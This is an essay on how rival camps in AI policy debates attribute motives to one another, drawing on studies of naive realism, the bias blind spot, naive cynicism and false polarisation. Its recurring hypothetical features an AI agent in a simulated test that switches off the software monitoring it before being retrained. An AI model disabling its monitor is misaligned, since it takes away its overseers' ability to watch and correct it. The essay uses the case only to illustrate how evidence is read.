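# How rival camps in AI policy debates misjudge each other's motives

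## The camps, and what it means to misrepresent a motive

Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) policy concern how dangerous the technology is, which of its dangers deserve attention first, and how tightly governments should restrain the companies that build it. Participants form loose camps around shared stances on AI, but the camps overlap and many people fit none of them. Members of one camp often explain another camp's views by its motives, such as money, power, ideology or indifference to suffering. A motive attribution is a claim about why someone holds or states a view. It differs from a claim about whether the view is true, though people easily move from one to the other.

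### The main camps

- AI safety is research and advocacy centred on severe risks from advanced AI. The gravest is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Many of the field's people and much of its money come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to seek the greatest good. Some members also hold longtermism, the view that people in the far future deserve great moral weight today.
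- AI ethics is research and advocacy centred on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans and jobs, surveillance, and the mistreatment of workers who filter toxic text for chatbots.
- Accelerationists want faster AI development and few legal limits. Their case, as a columnist in Prospect summarises it, is that AI will save lives and that we therefore owe speed to future generations. One such group calls itself e/acc, for "effective accelerationism". Its opponents are "doomers" in the mostly hostile slang of the debate.
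- The AI companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, build and sell the systems. Their leaders disagree in public about the risks.
- Sceptics think AI is overhyped. The linguist Emily Bender goes furthest: Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near.

These camps overlap. Bender is also a leading voice in AI ethics. OpenAI is a company, but the press introduced it as Elon Musk's attempt to stop AI from destroying the world, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

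Some writers prefer three groups to five, as in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), published on Schneier on Security. A 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, also uses three. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* sorts experts into those who worry about powerful people using AI, those who fear extinction, and those who fear missing AI's benefits. It argues that two of these groups line up against the third on almost every question. That accounts for some odd alliances. In the 2023 Munk Debate on existential risk, the enthusiast Yann LeCun of Meta argued on the same side as Melanie Mitchell, who doubted that AI could become powerful enough to pose such a risk in the near term.

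The scheme is worse at classifying individuals. It puts the researcher Gary Marcus in the power cluster and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, among the enthusiasts. Both had signed that spring's call for a pause in AI development, according to a report in The Verge that Joe.My.God. reproduced. Readers of the post objected that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't fit any of the groups, since they warn of existential risk and build the technology anyway. The poster conceded that positions need to be distinguished from people.

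*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the best-known boundary, between AI ethics and AI safety, starting with the stereotypes of each side. The stereotyped ethics researcher cares about inequality and bias, traces both to social structures, thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotyped safety researcher cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem, thinks the excitement is justified, believes that geopolitics and competition partly determine the future, and follows effective altruism and longtermism. Ethics researchers have called the safety side elitist and homogeneous, and have traced its concerns to eugenics. Safety researchers have dismissed ethics concerns as arguments about status or as "pet issues".

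Part of the contrast is real, and Bristow and two colleagues trace it partly to a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally think that continued development will eventually make it possible to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. Someone who finds the danger fanciful needs another explanation for why people warn about it. Bristow and colleagues say the disagreement fuels several disputes, including one over good faith.

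Much of the rest of the stereotypes is inaccurate. Both groups think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, worry that design flaws will be hard to reverse once they are in place, and support many of the same policies. On other questions, such as whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, many people hold combinations of views that match neither stereotype. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading, because "near-term" problems such as discrimination will last for the foreseeable future and "long-term" ones may do serious harm within a decade. Bristow and colleagues wrote a conceptual review without a survey, so they cannot say how many people believe the stereotypes, and showing how separately the two groups work requires network studies. They withheld some references to protect individuals, a sign of how sensitive the subject was.

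### From friction to party politics

The dispute predates ChatGPT. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) warned that the idea of two "camps" could lead researchers to make unfounded assumptions about each other. Their example was the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk at that time. Instead of dividing work into near-term and long-term, Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed four separate scales: how advanced the AI is, how distant its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. They placed most of their own work on the medium-to-long-term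 effects of fairly near-term AI, a combination that is easy to miss when the field is divided into two camps.

Calls for cooperation and reports of hostility followed. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), argued that both communities would get more policy made if they cooperated. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, described them to a general audience as deeply divided. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently taken leave to work on safety at OpenAI, told an audience that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), who works mostly on the safety side, writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the remark is exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

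The split became front-page news in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In it, the institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The letter drew 31,810 signatures. It combined the concerns of several camps, listing propaganda and lost jobs alongside "nonhuman minds" and loss of control. It also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two others on the harms of large language models.

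All four objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But they saw "fearmongering and AI hype" in the rest, and behind it "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" that ignores present harms. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

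Other replies mixed argument with suspicion in different proportions. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* went through the letter point by point. It argued that disinformation is easy to make but hard to distribute, so cheap text generation changes less than people fear. It also argued that the letter helped the companies by portraying them as makers of "otherworldly tools" and giving them a reason to keep their models closed. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* repeated a suggestion that Musk, who had signed the letter and was reportedly about to launch an AI lab, wanted the pause so he could catch up. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as "notably absent" from the letter.

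Two months later some company leaders did sign a warning. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. So did Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed, and called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel.

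Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. The AI researcher Andrew Ng also disagreed with the statement, but in *Existential risk?* he alleged no motive. He said that he had high regard for some of those who saw a danger and that he would talk to a few of them. That July, in a post that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender rejected the idea of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety as ahistorical.

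In September 2024 Bristow and colleagues wrote that mainstream party politics had not entirely co-opted the divide, because people on the left and the right took both sides on uncontrollable AI. The parties were drawn in soon after. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so most Republicans rejected a measure that their own leaders had backed. The next month technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections. The camps' vocabularies have also kept mixing. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a declaration against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. AI ethics researchers had made the same complaint about the companies for years.

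### Three questions and three errors

Many of the replies in 2023 did not separate three questions: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker gains from it. A company head who says that AI might kill everyone could be right but insincere, sincere but wrong, or sincere, right and making money from the claim. Each question also needs different evidence. Financial records show who gains, private messages and sacrifices made for a stated belief help show whether the speaker is sincere, and facts about AI determine whether it is dangerous.

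Some critics do keep the questions apart. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the pause letter's questions about nonhuman minds "ridiculous". Yet in a tweet that Techdirt quoted, he also described them as "valid long-term concerns" that people had "strategically deployed" to divert attention from present harms. He was objecting to how the concerns were used, which leaves open whether they are true. Bristow and colleagues list several ways talk of extinction benefits technology companies, from publicity to recruitment, and add that well-meaning academics can serve those interests without intending to. The Prospect columnist, who wants less attention for both the extinction camp and the accelerationists, grants that both are sincere.

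People can misrepresent someone's motives in three ways. The first is to attribute a motive that the person lacks. In a manifesto quoted in Prospect, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused people concerned with "tech ethics", "risk management" and the like of embracing a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering and death. Few people are likely to have taken up risk management for that reason.

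A misrepresentation can also present a minor motive as the only one. Suppose Musk did hope that a pause would help his new lab. That hope would not explain all of his worry, because he had helped found OpenAI in 2015, years before he had the new lab, with the announced aim of averting disaster.

A misrepresentation can also assign one member's motive to a whole group. Musk's motives for signing the Future of Life Institute's letter reveal very little about the other signatories. Logicians call a careless step from the parts to the whole the fallacy of composition, and the reverse step the fallacy of division. Concluding that everyone who signed the letter is longtermist because the institute is longtermist would be a fallacy of division. Gebru and colleagues called the institute longtermist but did not draw that conclusion about everyone who signed. They said separately that they were dismayed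 to see so many computing professionals sign.

### When a motive counts as evidence

Even when a speaker does stand to gain, as an accuser says, the claim may still be true. Logic textbooks have several names for the mistake of assuming it is false, including the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin. In an example from *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the tobacco industry argued against smoking bans by pointing out that Nazi Germany had passed the first public one, but smoking causes cancer regardless of who discovered that first.

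The circumstantial ad hominem, a close relative, attributes an opponent's position to what Hitchcock's *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) calls "some self-interested motive or dogmatic bias". The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* is a factory owner's study that finds pollution within legal limits. The study may be sound even though it is self-serving.

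Poisoning the well means trying to discredit a speaker in advance. An audience that has heard "anyone with EA money will say AI is dangerous" will take the next warning from such a person as confirmation of the charge. "Anyone at an AI company will say the risks are manageable" has the same effect on reassurances from people at AI companies.

Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) explains why a belief's origins can support it more easily than refute it. A belief that comes from a reliable process, such as good eyesight in daylight, is probably true. Wishful thinking or a magic eight-ball gives a belief no such support, but the belief may still be true, since an eight-ball is right half the time. To conclude from its origin that a belief is false, a critic would have to show that the process behind it is "anti-reliable", producing more false beliefs than true ones, and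 such processes are rare.

Probability theory gives the same result. When a speaker asserts p, a listener should update by the rule

odds after = odds before × P(speaker asserts p, if p is true) ÷ P(speaker asserts p, if p is false).

If a speaker would assert p for profit whether or not p is true, the assertion is equally likely in both cases and should not change the listener's odds on p. The assertion is not evidence for p, but the listener has no reason to become more doubtful of p.

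This discount applies where the speaker's word is the evidence. *Failing to Engage*, an open textbook by the CAUL OER Collective, gives the example of a theft. If a known liar simply says that Tracy did it, the liar's record is a good reason for doubt. If the liar argues that Tracy is very probably the thief because nobody else knew Tracy's PIN, the record does not rebut the argument, and listeners have to ask whether the premise is true and whether the conclusion follows. The record becomes relevant again if they have only the liar's word for the premise. An ad hominem fallacy can therefore be described as treating an argument as if it were testimony. In *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, Yap warns that bias, especially unconscious bias, can make such an attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

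Much of the AI debate is testimony. When a company reports how an unreleased model behaved in internal tests, outsiders usually cannot check the report, so the company's interests are a good reason to discount it or ask for access. By contrast, anyone can compare the argument about disinformation in AI Snake Oil with what has happened since, so its writers' motives hardly matter.

The extinction statement is close to pure testimony. It contains no argument, and the Center for AI Safety says it is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the risk seriously. Its force comes from the people who signed it, so it is fair to examine their interests. Klement describes the inference that such a list invites, which is that the claim is probably true because the best explanation for so many experts believing it is that they have seen good evidence. A critic may legitimately offer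 a better explanation, such as money or intellectual fashion. If the critic is right, the inference fails, though the danger may still be real. The same reply applies to a list of experts who dismiss the danger.

Many cases fall in between. Some technical arguments can be checked in principle, but few listeners have the time or training to do it, and a speaker with a stake in the outcome can mislead them by leaving out relevant facts, even if everything the speaker says is true. Knowing the speaker's motive then gives listeners a good reason to look for what is missing and to ask someone with the opposite interest. The motive matters less as more of the argument is checked.

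## How a disagreement becomes a judgement of motive

Knowing why someone makes a claim can help a listener who has to take it on trust. But people rarely wait for evidence before deciding what an opponent's motive is, and psychologists have studied how they decide. Their experiments concerned party politics, war, marriage and university admissions, so the results apply to disputes about AI only by analogy, which is closer for some findings than for others.

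### Why the facts fail to persuade

Imagine that a safety researcher and an accelerationist read the same test report. An AI agent doing office work in a simulation switched off the software monitoring it. The developer retrained the agent, and in the next round of tests it left the monitor alone. The researcher takes the misbehaviour as a warning that people will lose control of such systems, while the accelerationist takes the successful retraining as a sign that ordinary engineering can fix them. Each urges the other to read the report again, but neither changes their mind.

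Both camps are likely to find their disagreement baffling because of naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is, which the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described in the mid-1990s. A naive realist expects other reasonable people to reach the same view once they have the same information, and if they don't, assumes the explanation must lie in them. *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action* (Sherman, Nelson and Ross, 2003) sets out the usual order of explanations. People first suppose that their opponents lack information and will come round when they get it. If the opponents see the facts and still disagree, people conclude that those opponents are looking through "the prism of ideology, self-interest, group interest" or some other distortion.

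People often doubt their opponents' intelligence as they move from disagreeing with them to judging their motives. Gustav Ichheiser wrote in 1949 that we attribute such differences to "some basic intellectual and moral defect" in other people (quoted in Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2004).

In the example, the researcher might first assume that the accelerationist has not followed the technical work on controlling AI, and send some papers. The accelerationist reads them and remains unimpressed. The researcher now wonders whether the accelerationist can reason about dangers that have not happened yet, and then remembers that the accelerationist invests in AI start-ups. Meanwhile, the accelerationist has been sending the researcher histories of technologies that frightened people and turned out well. When those have no effect, the accelerationist starts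 to think that the researcher confuses science fiction with forecasting, and then notices that the researcher's salary comes from a foundation worried about extinction.

Ross saw the same pattern in conflicts with much more at stake. In a podcast interview (*Transcript*, You Are Not So Smart), he describes his work on meetings between opposing groups in Northern Ireland and the Middle East. Many well-meaning people wanted to meet the other side to explain how things really were. If the other side listened and still disagreed, they took that as proof that it was unreasonable. Ross says that in 40 years, nobody told him they wanted a meeting because they themselves might be wrong.

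People who reason this way overlook an explanation in which neither side is at fault. Suppose both readers of the test report think the misbehaviour is twice as likely if AI is heading out of human control as if it isn't, and the successful retraining half as likely. The researcher starts out thinking loss of control has a 50% chance. The misbehaviour raises that to 67%, and the retraining brings it back to 50%. The accelerationist starts at 1%, rises to 2% and returns to 1%. They have weighed the evidence identically, but each still sees that it didn't change the other's mind. The gap between safety and ethics researchers that Bristow and colleagues described is of this kind.

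Naive realists know that experience has shaped their opinions. But as Sherman and colleagues point out, they treat their own experience as a source of enlightenment and their opponents' experience as a source of bias. One example in the podcast interview is former US vice-president Dick Cheney's views on same-sex marriage. People think his daughter either enlightened him or biased him on the subject, depending on their own position. Similarly, someone who has worked at an AI company for years can seem to one listener like an expert who has seen the systems up close and to another like someone who has absorbed the company's outlook.

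Once people attribute their opponents' position to an ideology, they expect that ideology to determine their opponents' views on other subjects too, so they overestimate how far apart the two sides are.

### Looking inward and finding no bias

People could escape the sequence by asking whether they are the biased ones, but Pronin, Gilovich and Ross explain why the question seldom helps. Most people are willing to ask it now and then, but they usually can't feel their own biases. When they look inward, they find what seem like good reasons for their belief. They give great weight to this self-examination and much less to an opponent's report of the same thing. When the accelerationist says "I considered the danger carefully and it didn't convince me", the researcher can't observe that consideration but can more easily see the accelerationist's investments.

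In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford psychology students, who rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each one. The mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. One of the eight biases was letting self-interest colour one's judgement of the greater good, a common accusation in AI disputes.

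Students at an elite university might reasonably think they reason better than most Americans, so Pronin, Lin and Ross asked the next year's class of 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. The students still rated themselves less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85 for their classmates, though the gap was smaller than before and statistically significant for only four of the eight biases taken singly. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport found a similar gap. The students claimed no advantage over their classmates in procrastination or fear of public speaking, which people notice in themselves. They seem to have overlooked faults they couldn't feel, rather than simply having a high opinion of themselves.

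Telling people about a bias did little to help them see it in themselves. In another experiment, 91 students rated themselves against their peers on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70% to 80% of people overrate themselves in this way. Of the 79, only 24% accepted that their ratings were too flattering, while 63% said the ratings were accurate and 13% said they were too modest.

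Another experiment tested whether people notice a bias in someone else while showing it themselves. Pairs of students took a sham test of "social intelligence", and the experimenter randomly gave one a high score and the other a low score. In most pairs, the student with the high score had a higher opinion of the test than the student with the low score. The students in those pairs said the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a scale from 1 to 7) more than their own (3.57). On a second question, about a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was not statistically significant.

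*I AM Being Fair* describes participants who learned about the tendency to favour people they like and were asked to correct for it, but failed. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) reports that even children often say they are less susceptible to bias than others. Ross also had students read questionnaires their peers had filled in. According to Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?*, the students attributed the answers of like-minded peers to reason and those of peers who disagreed to error.

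Camps that pride themselves on careful reasoning can take little reassurance from these findings. Many people in AI safety have read widely about cognitive biases, on LessWrong and elsewhere. This may have improved their thinking in other ways, but it also gives them more faults to find in an opponent.

### How self-interest comes to explain so much

An opponent's bias could come from many sources, including upbringing, friends or a bad experience. People are especially quick to attribute it to self-interest, and they tend to expect more self-interest than they find.

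Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, asked married couples, video game enthusiasts, debaters and darts players to divide up responsibility for good and bad results they had produced jointly, and to estimate how others would divide it. Participants overestimated how self-serving the others would be, an expectation Kruger and Gilovich called naive cynicism. The law scholars Benforado and Hanson (2008), in *Naïve Cynicism*, argued that it helps false perceptions persist in policy debates.

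Miller and Ratner (1998) found a similar error in predictions about what people want. Their participants overestimated how much a payment would affect people's willingness to give blood. They also overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers would differ over smoking restrictions. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Brick and colleagues (2021) repeated both studies with preregistered plans and got the same results. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists no other attempt in its entry *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*.

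The smoking study is the closest to the AI debate, where people often infer someone's view of regulation from their employer or funder. But a smoker who faces a new restriction stands to lose some convenience, while the founder of an AI company may stand to lose billions of dollars, and an advocate's whole career may depend on one foundation. Self-interest could easily influence them more than it influenced the smokers, so the experiments don't rule out self-interest in the AI debate. They are a reason to check an accusation of self-interest before believing it, since people make such accusations too readily.

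People also attribute self-interest selectively. Reeder and colleagues (2005), in *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions*, asked people about the motives behind the Iraq war. Opponents of the war saw more selfish motives than its supporters did. The same pattern appeared when respondents judged ordinary citizens who had taken a side on the war, and when the subject was abortion or gay marriage. A press report quoted in Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?* says both sides of the war debate made the same error, thinking that those who agreed with them acted on principle and those who disagreed acted out of narrow self-interest. Reeder told the reporter that we find it hard to believe that people who reach a different conclusion did so "in good faith".

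In the study by Reeder and colleagues that covered several issues, the negative judgements came mainly from people who were highly involved in the issue. If the AI debate follows the same pattern, the researchers, executives and campaigners who do most of the talking will misjudge each other's motives more than the public does, and their accusations will be a poor guide to how suspicious people generally are.

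### Scientists explaining other scientists

Scientists might seem better protected because they are trained to argue from evidence. In *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay examined how biochemists talked about a long dispute over how cells make ATP, the molecule that powers most cell activity. The British biochemist Peter Mitchell had proposed that cells make it by pumping protons across a membrane. Many specialists resisted the idea for years, and Mitchell won the Nobel Prize for it in 1978.

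Gilbert and Mulkay interviewed more than 30 biochemists and compared what they said with what they published. When the scientists explained why they held their own view, they generally said they had based it on the experiments. When they explained why a colleague was wrong, they talked about strong personalities, prejudice, rivalry, and people's reluctance to give up a theory after investing years in it. Their rivals explained the disagreement the same way, with the roles reversed. Almost none of this appeared in their scientific papers, where everyone wrote as though their conclusions followed directly from the data.

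Gilbert and Mulkay were studying how scientists talk, so they did not try to settle which of these accounts was accurate. Neither an interview nor the outcome of the dispute can establish whether ambition kept a biochemist from accepting a result. Mitchell's supporters were largely right about the chemistry, but they could still have been wrong about why their colleagues resisted it.

The two readers of the AI test report could fit this description. If each wrote a paper about the agent that switched off its monitor, both papers would discuss the test and the retraining. The readers would bring up the investments and the foundation grant over dinner or on social media, where researchers now say publicly much of what the biochemists said in private interviews.

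### Love of one's own side, hatred of the other

A negotiator can bargain with a selfish opponent, but people in a long conflict often judge the other side more harshly, as acting out of hatred. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) tested this in five studies in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*. Motive attribution asymmetry is the tendency to attribute one's own side's part in a conflict to love for its members, and the other side's part to hatred.

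Waytz and colleagues first recruited 285 Americans online. Each participant rated either their own party or the opposing one on how far it was motivated in a conflict by empathy, compassion and kindness towards its own members, and how far by dislike, indifference and hatred towards the other party. The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Israelis, by telephone, and of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, face to face. They asked whether love of their own side or hatred of the other led many Israelis to support bombing Gaza and many Palestinians to support firing rockets into Israel.

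| Who answered | Scale | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 US Democrats and Republicans | 1–7 | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 1–4 | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 1–4 | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

In all three groups, the pattern reversed between people's own side and the other side. The effect size of the reversal (partial eta squared) was 0.23 for the Americans, 0.50 for the Israelis and 0.24 for the Palestinians, which means it accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the variation in ratings that other effects leave unexplained. The Palestinians rated their own side's hatred almost as high as its love, though they too saw far more hatred than love in their opponents. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) report in their *Supporting Information* that the contrast was sharper when people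 had to choose a single motive. Among the Israelis, 72% chose love as their own side's motive and 90% chose hatred as the Palestinians' motive. Among the Palestinians, 58% chose love as their own side's motive and 83% chose hatred as the Israelis' motive.

In another survey, of 498 Israelis, those who saw more hatred and less love behind Palestinian violence were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and more convinced that Palestinians could never change (0.27). These correlations are modest and don't show which belief came first. Waytz and colleagues also asked some participants to imagine how a typical Palestinian saw the conflict, or how such a person cared for family and grieved for the dead. Neither exercise changed the motives they attributed to Palestinians. Of all the participants who chose a single motive, 91% chose hatred.

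Offering money for accuracy worked better. In the last study, 331 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties' motives. Before rating the opposing party, some learned that the most accurate participant would win $12. Those without the offer rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those with it rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. Each rating differed by about half a standard deviation. Participants with the incentive were also slightly more optimistic about resolving the conflict, but they were not significantly more willing to negotiate.

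For this prize, an answer counted as accurate if it matched the motives that members of the other party had reported for themselves. The experiment shows that people can guess better how their opponents see themselves when they have a reason to try. It can't show that the opponents' account of themselves is true, and most people describe their own motives kindly. Waytz and colleagues allow for this by using "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, which need not be a mistake.

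In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) wrote that nobody had yet replicated the main finding, and then replicated it with two samples of Democrats and Republicans. The effect was about as large as in the original American study (0.26 in both samples), and it was still there when 500 people from the second sample answered again three months later (0.32). They did not repeat the experiment with payments, whose result is more useful to anyone hoping to reduce hostility.

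Hughes and Stewart also asked how threatened people felt by the other party. Those who felt more threatened saw worse motives in it but judged their own party's motives no differently. Threat accounted for about 12% of the variation in judgements of the other party in one sample and 9% in the other. Because they measured threat and did not manipulate it, suspicion could be producing the sense of threat. Either way, the link is troubling for the AI debate, where some people fear that their opponents will get everyone killed and others fear that delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

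The American measure of "hatred" included indifference, so it is relevant to quarrels about AI even though the word may seem too strong for most of them. People in this debate often accuse each other of not caring who gets hurt, and some go further and allege a wish for harm, as Andreessen did in his manifesto. In the example, the researcher and the accelerationist are both acting out of concern for people, but neither can see that concern in the other. The researcher wants to protect people from a disaster and decides that the accelerationist doesn't care whether one happens. The accelerationist wants new medicines to reach the sick sooner and decides that the researcher would rather let them die than take a risk.

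Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, describe what tends to happen next as a "bias-perception conflict spiral". People who disagree see each other as biased, so they act in ways that escalate the conflict, which makes them look even more biased. Suppose the researcher tells the accelerationist that every investor has too much money at stake to see the danger. The accelerationist, who has examined their own motives and found only good reasons, hears an insult from someone who has run out of arguments, and will probably respond by bringing up the researcher's foundation grant.

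## How unflattering assumptions spread through a group

Most members of a camp rarely talk to an opponent at any length. They learn about the other camp from their own side and from whatever posts happen to reach them, and both sources tend to make it look more extreme and hostile than it is. Eventually the group seems to take it for granted that the other camp is greedy or callous, so nobody has to argue for it. Here too, most of the evidence comes from party politics.

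### Exaggerating the distance between two sides

In 1986 a passing car killed Michael Griffith, a young Black man, as he fled a group of white pursuers in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) used the case in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* to measure false polarisation, the tendency to overestimate how far apart two sides' views are. They gave Stanford students a one-page summary of the case and asked how much they believed each of a dozen statements about it, some damaging to the pursuers and some to Griffith. They turned the answers into a score from 0 (harshest on Griffith) to 100 (harshest on the pursuers). Each student also guessed how the study's liberals and conservatives would answer.

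| | Liberals' score | Conservatives' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 63.2 | 54.2 | 8.9 |
| Guesses by 23 liberals | 68.9 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Guesses by 20 conservatives | 72.9 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| Guesses by 16 neutrals | 74.1 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Liberals and conservatives differed, but everyone guessed a gap about four times too large. Most of the error was in guesses about the conservatives. None of the 20 conservatives was as hard on Griffith as the average that liberals, neutrals or the conservatives themselves had predicted.

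Neutral participants had no side to defend, yet they guessed the widest gap between the two sides, so hostility to an opponent can't be the whole explanation. People on each side also exaggerated how extreme their own side was. A typical conservative in this study thought they were unusually moderate and that other conservatives were hardliners.

The students also rated how much political ideology influenced people's answers, including their own. Liberals rated its influence on their own judgement at 4.2, and conservatives rated its influence on theirs at 3.7. Both groups rated its influence on other people higher, between 5.1 and 5.7, whether those people were allies or opponents.

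A companion study of the abortion debate, which Robinson and colleagues ran in 1989, had more mixed results. Campus activists overestimated how differently the two sides felt about women who chose abortion. The real gap in sympathy was 2.0 points, but the two sides guessed 3.3 and 3.7. When students predicted the effects of restricting abortion, however, they sometimes underestimated the disagreement. Every strongly pro-choice student expected more deaths from illegal abortions, while both sides had guessed that not all of them would. The samples were small and came from one university, and some students may have pictured a stereotypical opponent when asked about an average one.

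Robinson and colleagues suggest why ordinary experience doesn't correct the error. In an argument, people defend their position and keep quiet about their doubts. They are also careful about admitting doubts to allies, who may respond with coolness, suspicion or even ostracism. Everyone therefore hears an unrepresentative sample of opinion from both allies and opponents. Robinson and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is easy to imagine it applying to AI policy. A safety researcher who thinks a proposed licensing law would do more harm than good may tell a friend but not say so on a panel. An accelerationist who worries about AI-designed pathogens may do the same. Each omission makes the camp look more uniform than it is, both to its own members and to its opponents.

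### Guessing what opponents think of us

Each camp also has beliefs about how the other camp sees it, which psychologists call meta-perceptions. In *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) tested how accurate such beliefs are in seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 participants in all.

In the basic design, Democrats and Republicans read about one party trying to change a rule in a way that could hurt the other, such as by making a governor from the other party disclose tax returns. Some participants read that their own party was behind the change and guessed how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was behind it and said how much they disliked it themselves. Both parties expected far more dislike than their opponents reported, and neither party guessed significantly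 worse than the other.

People made this error when the parties were competing. When the party in the story gave something up, for example by sharing control of a board that drew voting districts, people predicted the other side's reaction about correctly. AI camps compete for the same laws, and often for the same funding and attention, so the result for competing parties is probably more relevant to them.

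One experiment replaced the parties with men and women in disputes over schools and workplaces. Men and women expected similar amounts of resentment from each other. The men's guesses were close, because women did report a lot, but men reported much less than the women expected. Two AI camps could likewise be equally suspicious of each other even if one is more mistaken.

These beliefs also affect how people judge motives. Lees and Cikara found that participants who expected more dislike from the other party were more likely to accuse it of deliberately obstructing the process. That was a correlation, but in a later experiment with 1,122 people, telling participants how the other side really reacted lowered their ratings of deliberate obstruction by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. So the mistaken belief seems to be one cause of the accusation, though a small one.

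*The general fault in our fault lines* (Ruggeri et al., 2021) repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a local division in each, such as pro-Russian and pro-EU parties in Serbia or Arabs and Jews in Israel. In the United States, people's average negative reaction was 45.8 out of 100, but their opponents guessed 68.7. According to the accompanying tables, guesses were too high in 25 of the 26 countries, by between 8 points in Bulgaria and 39 in Puerto Rico, which the study counted separately from the United States. The exception was Sudan, where the guessed and actual reactions were both about 63. Because electricity and internet access in Sudan were unreliable, the researcher there collected answers on paper at youth meetings and political functions, so either the country or the method could explain the difference.

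Most of the proposals in these studies were fairly dull, such as renaming a highway or banning anonymous donations. In *Political Polarization*, published by Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, Ruggeri says that opposing parties do differ, particularly on prominent issues like guns and reproductive healthcare, but are often closer on issues that get less coverage. Lees and Cikara acknowledge that participants may also have played down their own annoyance, which would make their opponents' guesses look less accurate than they were.

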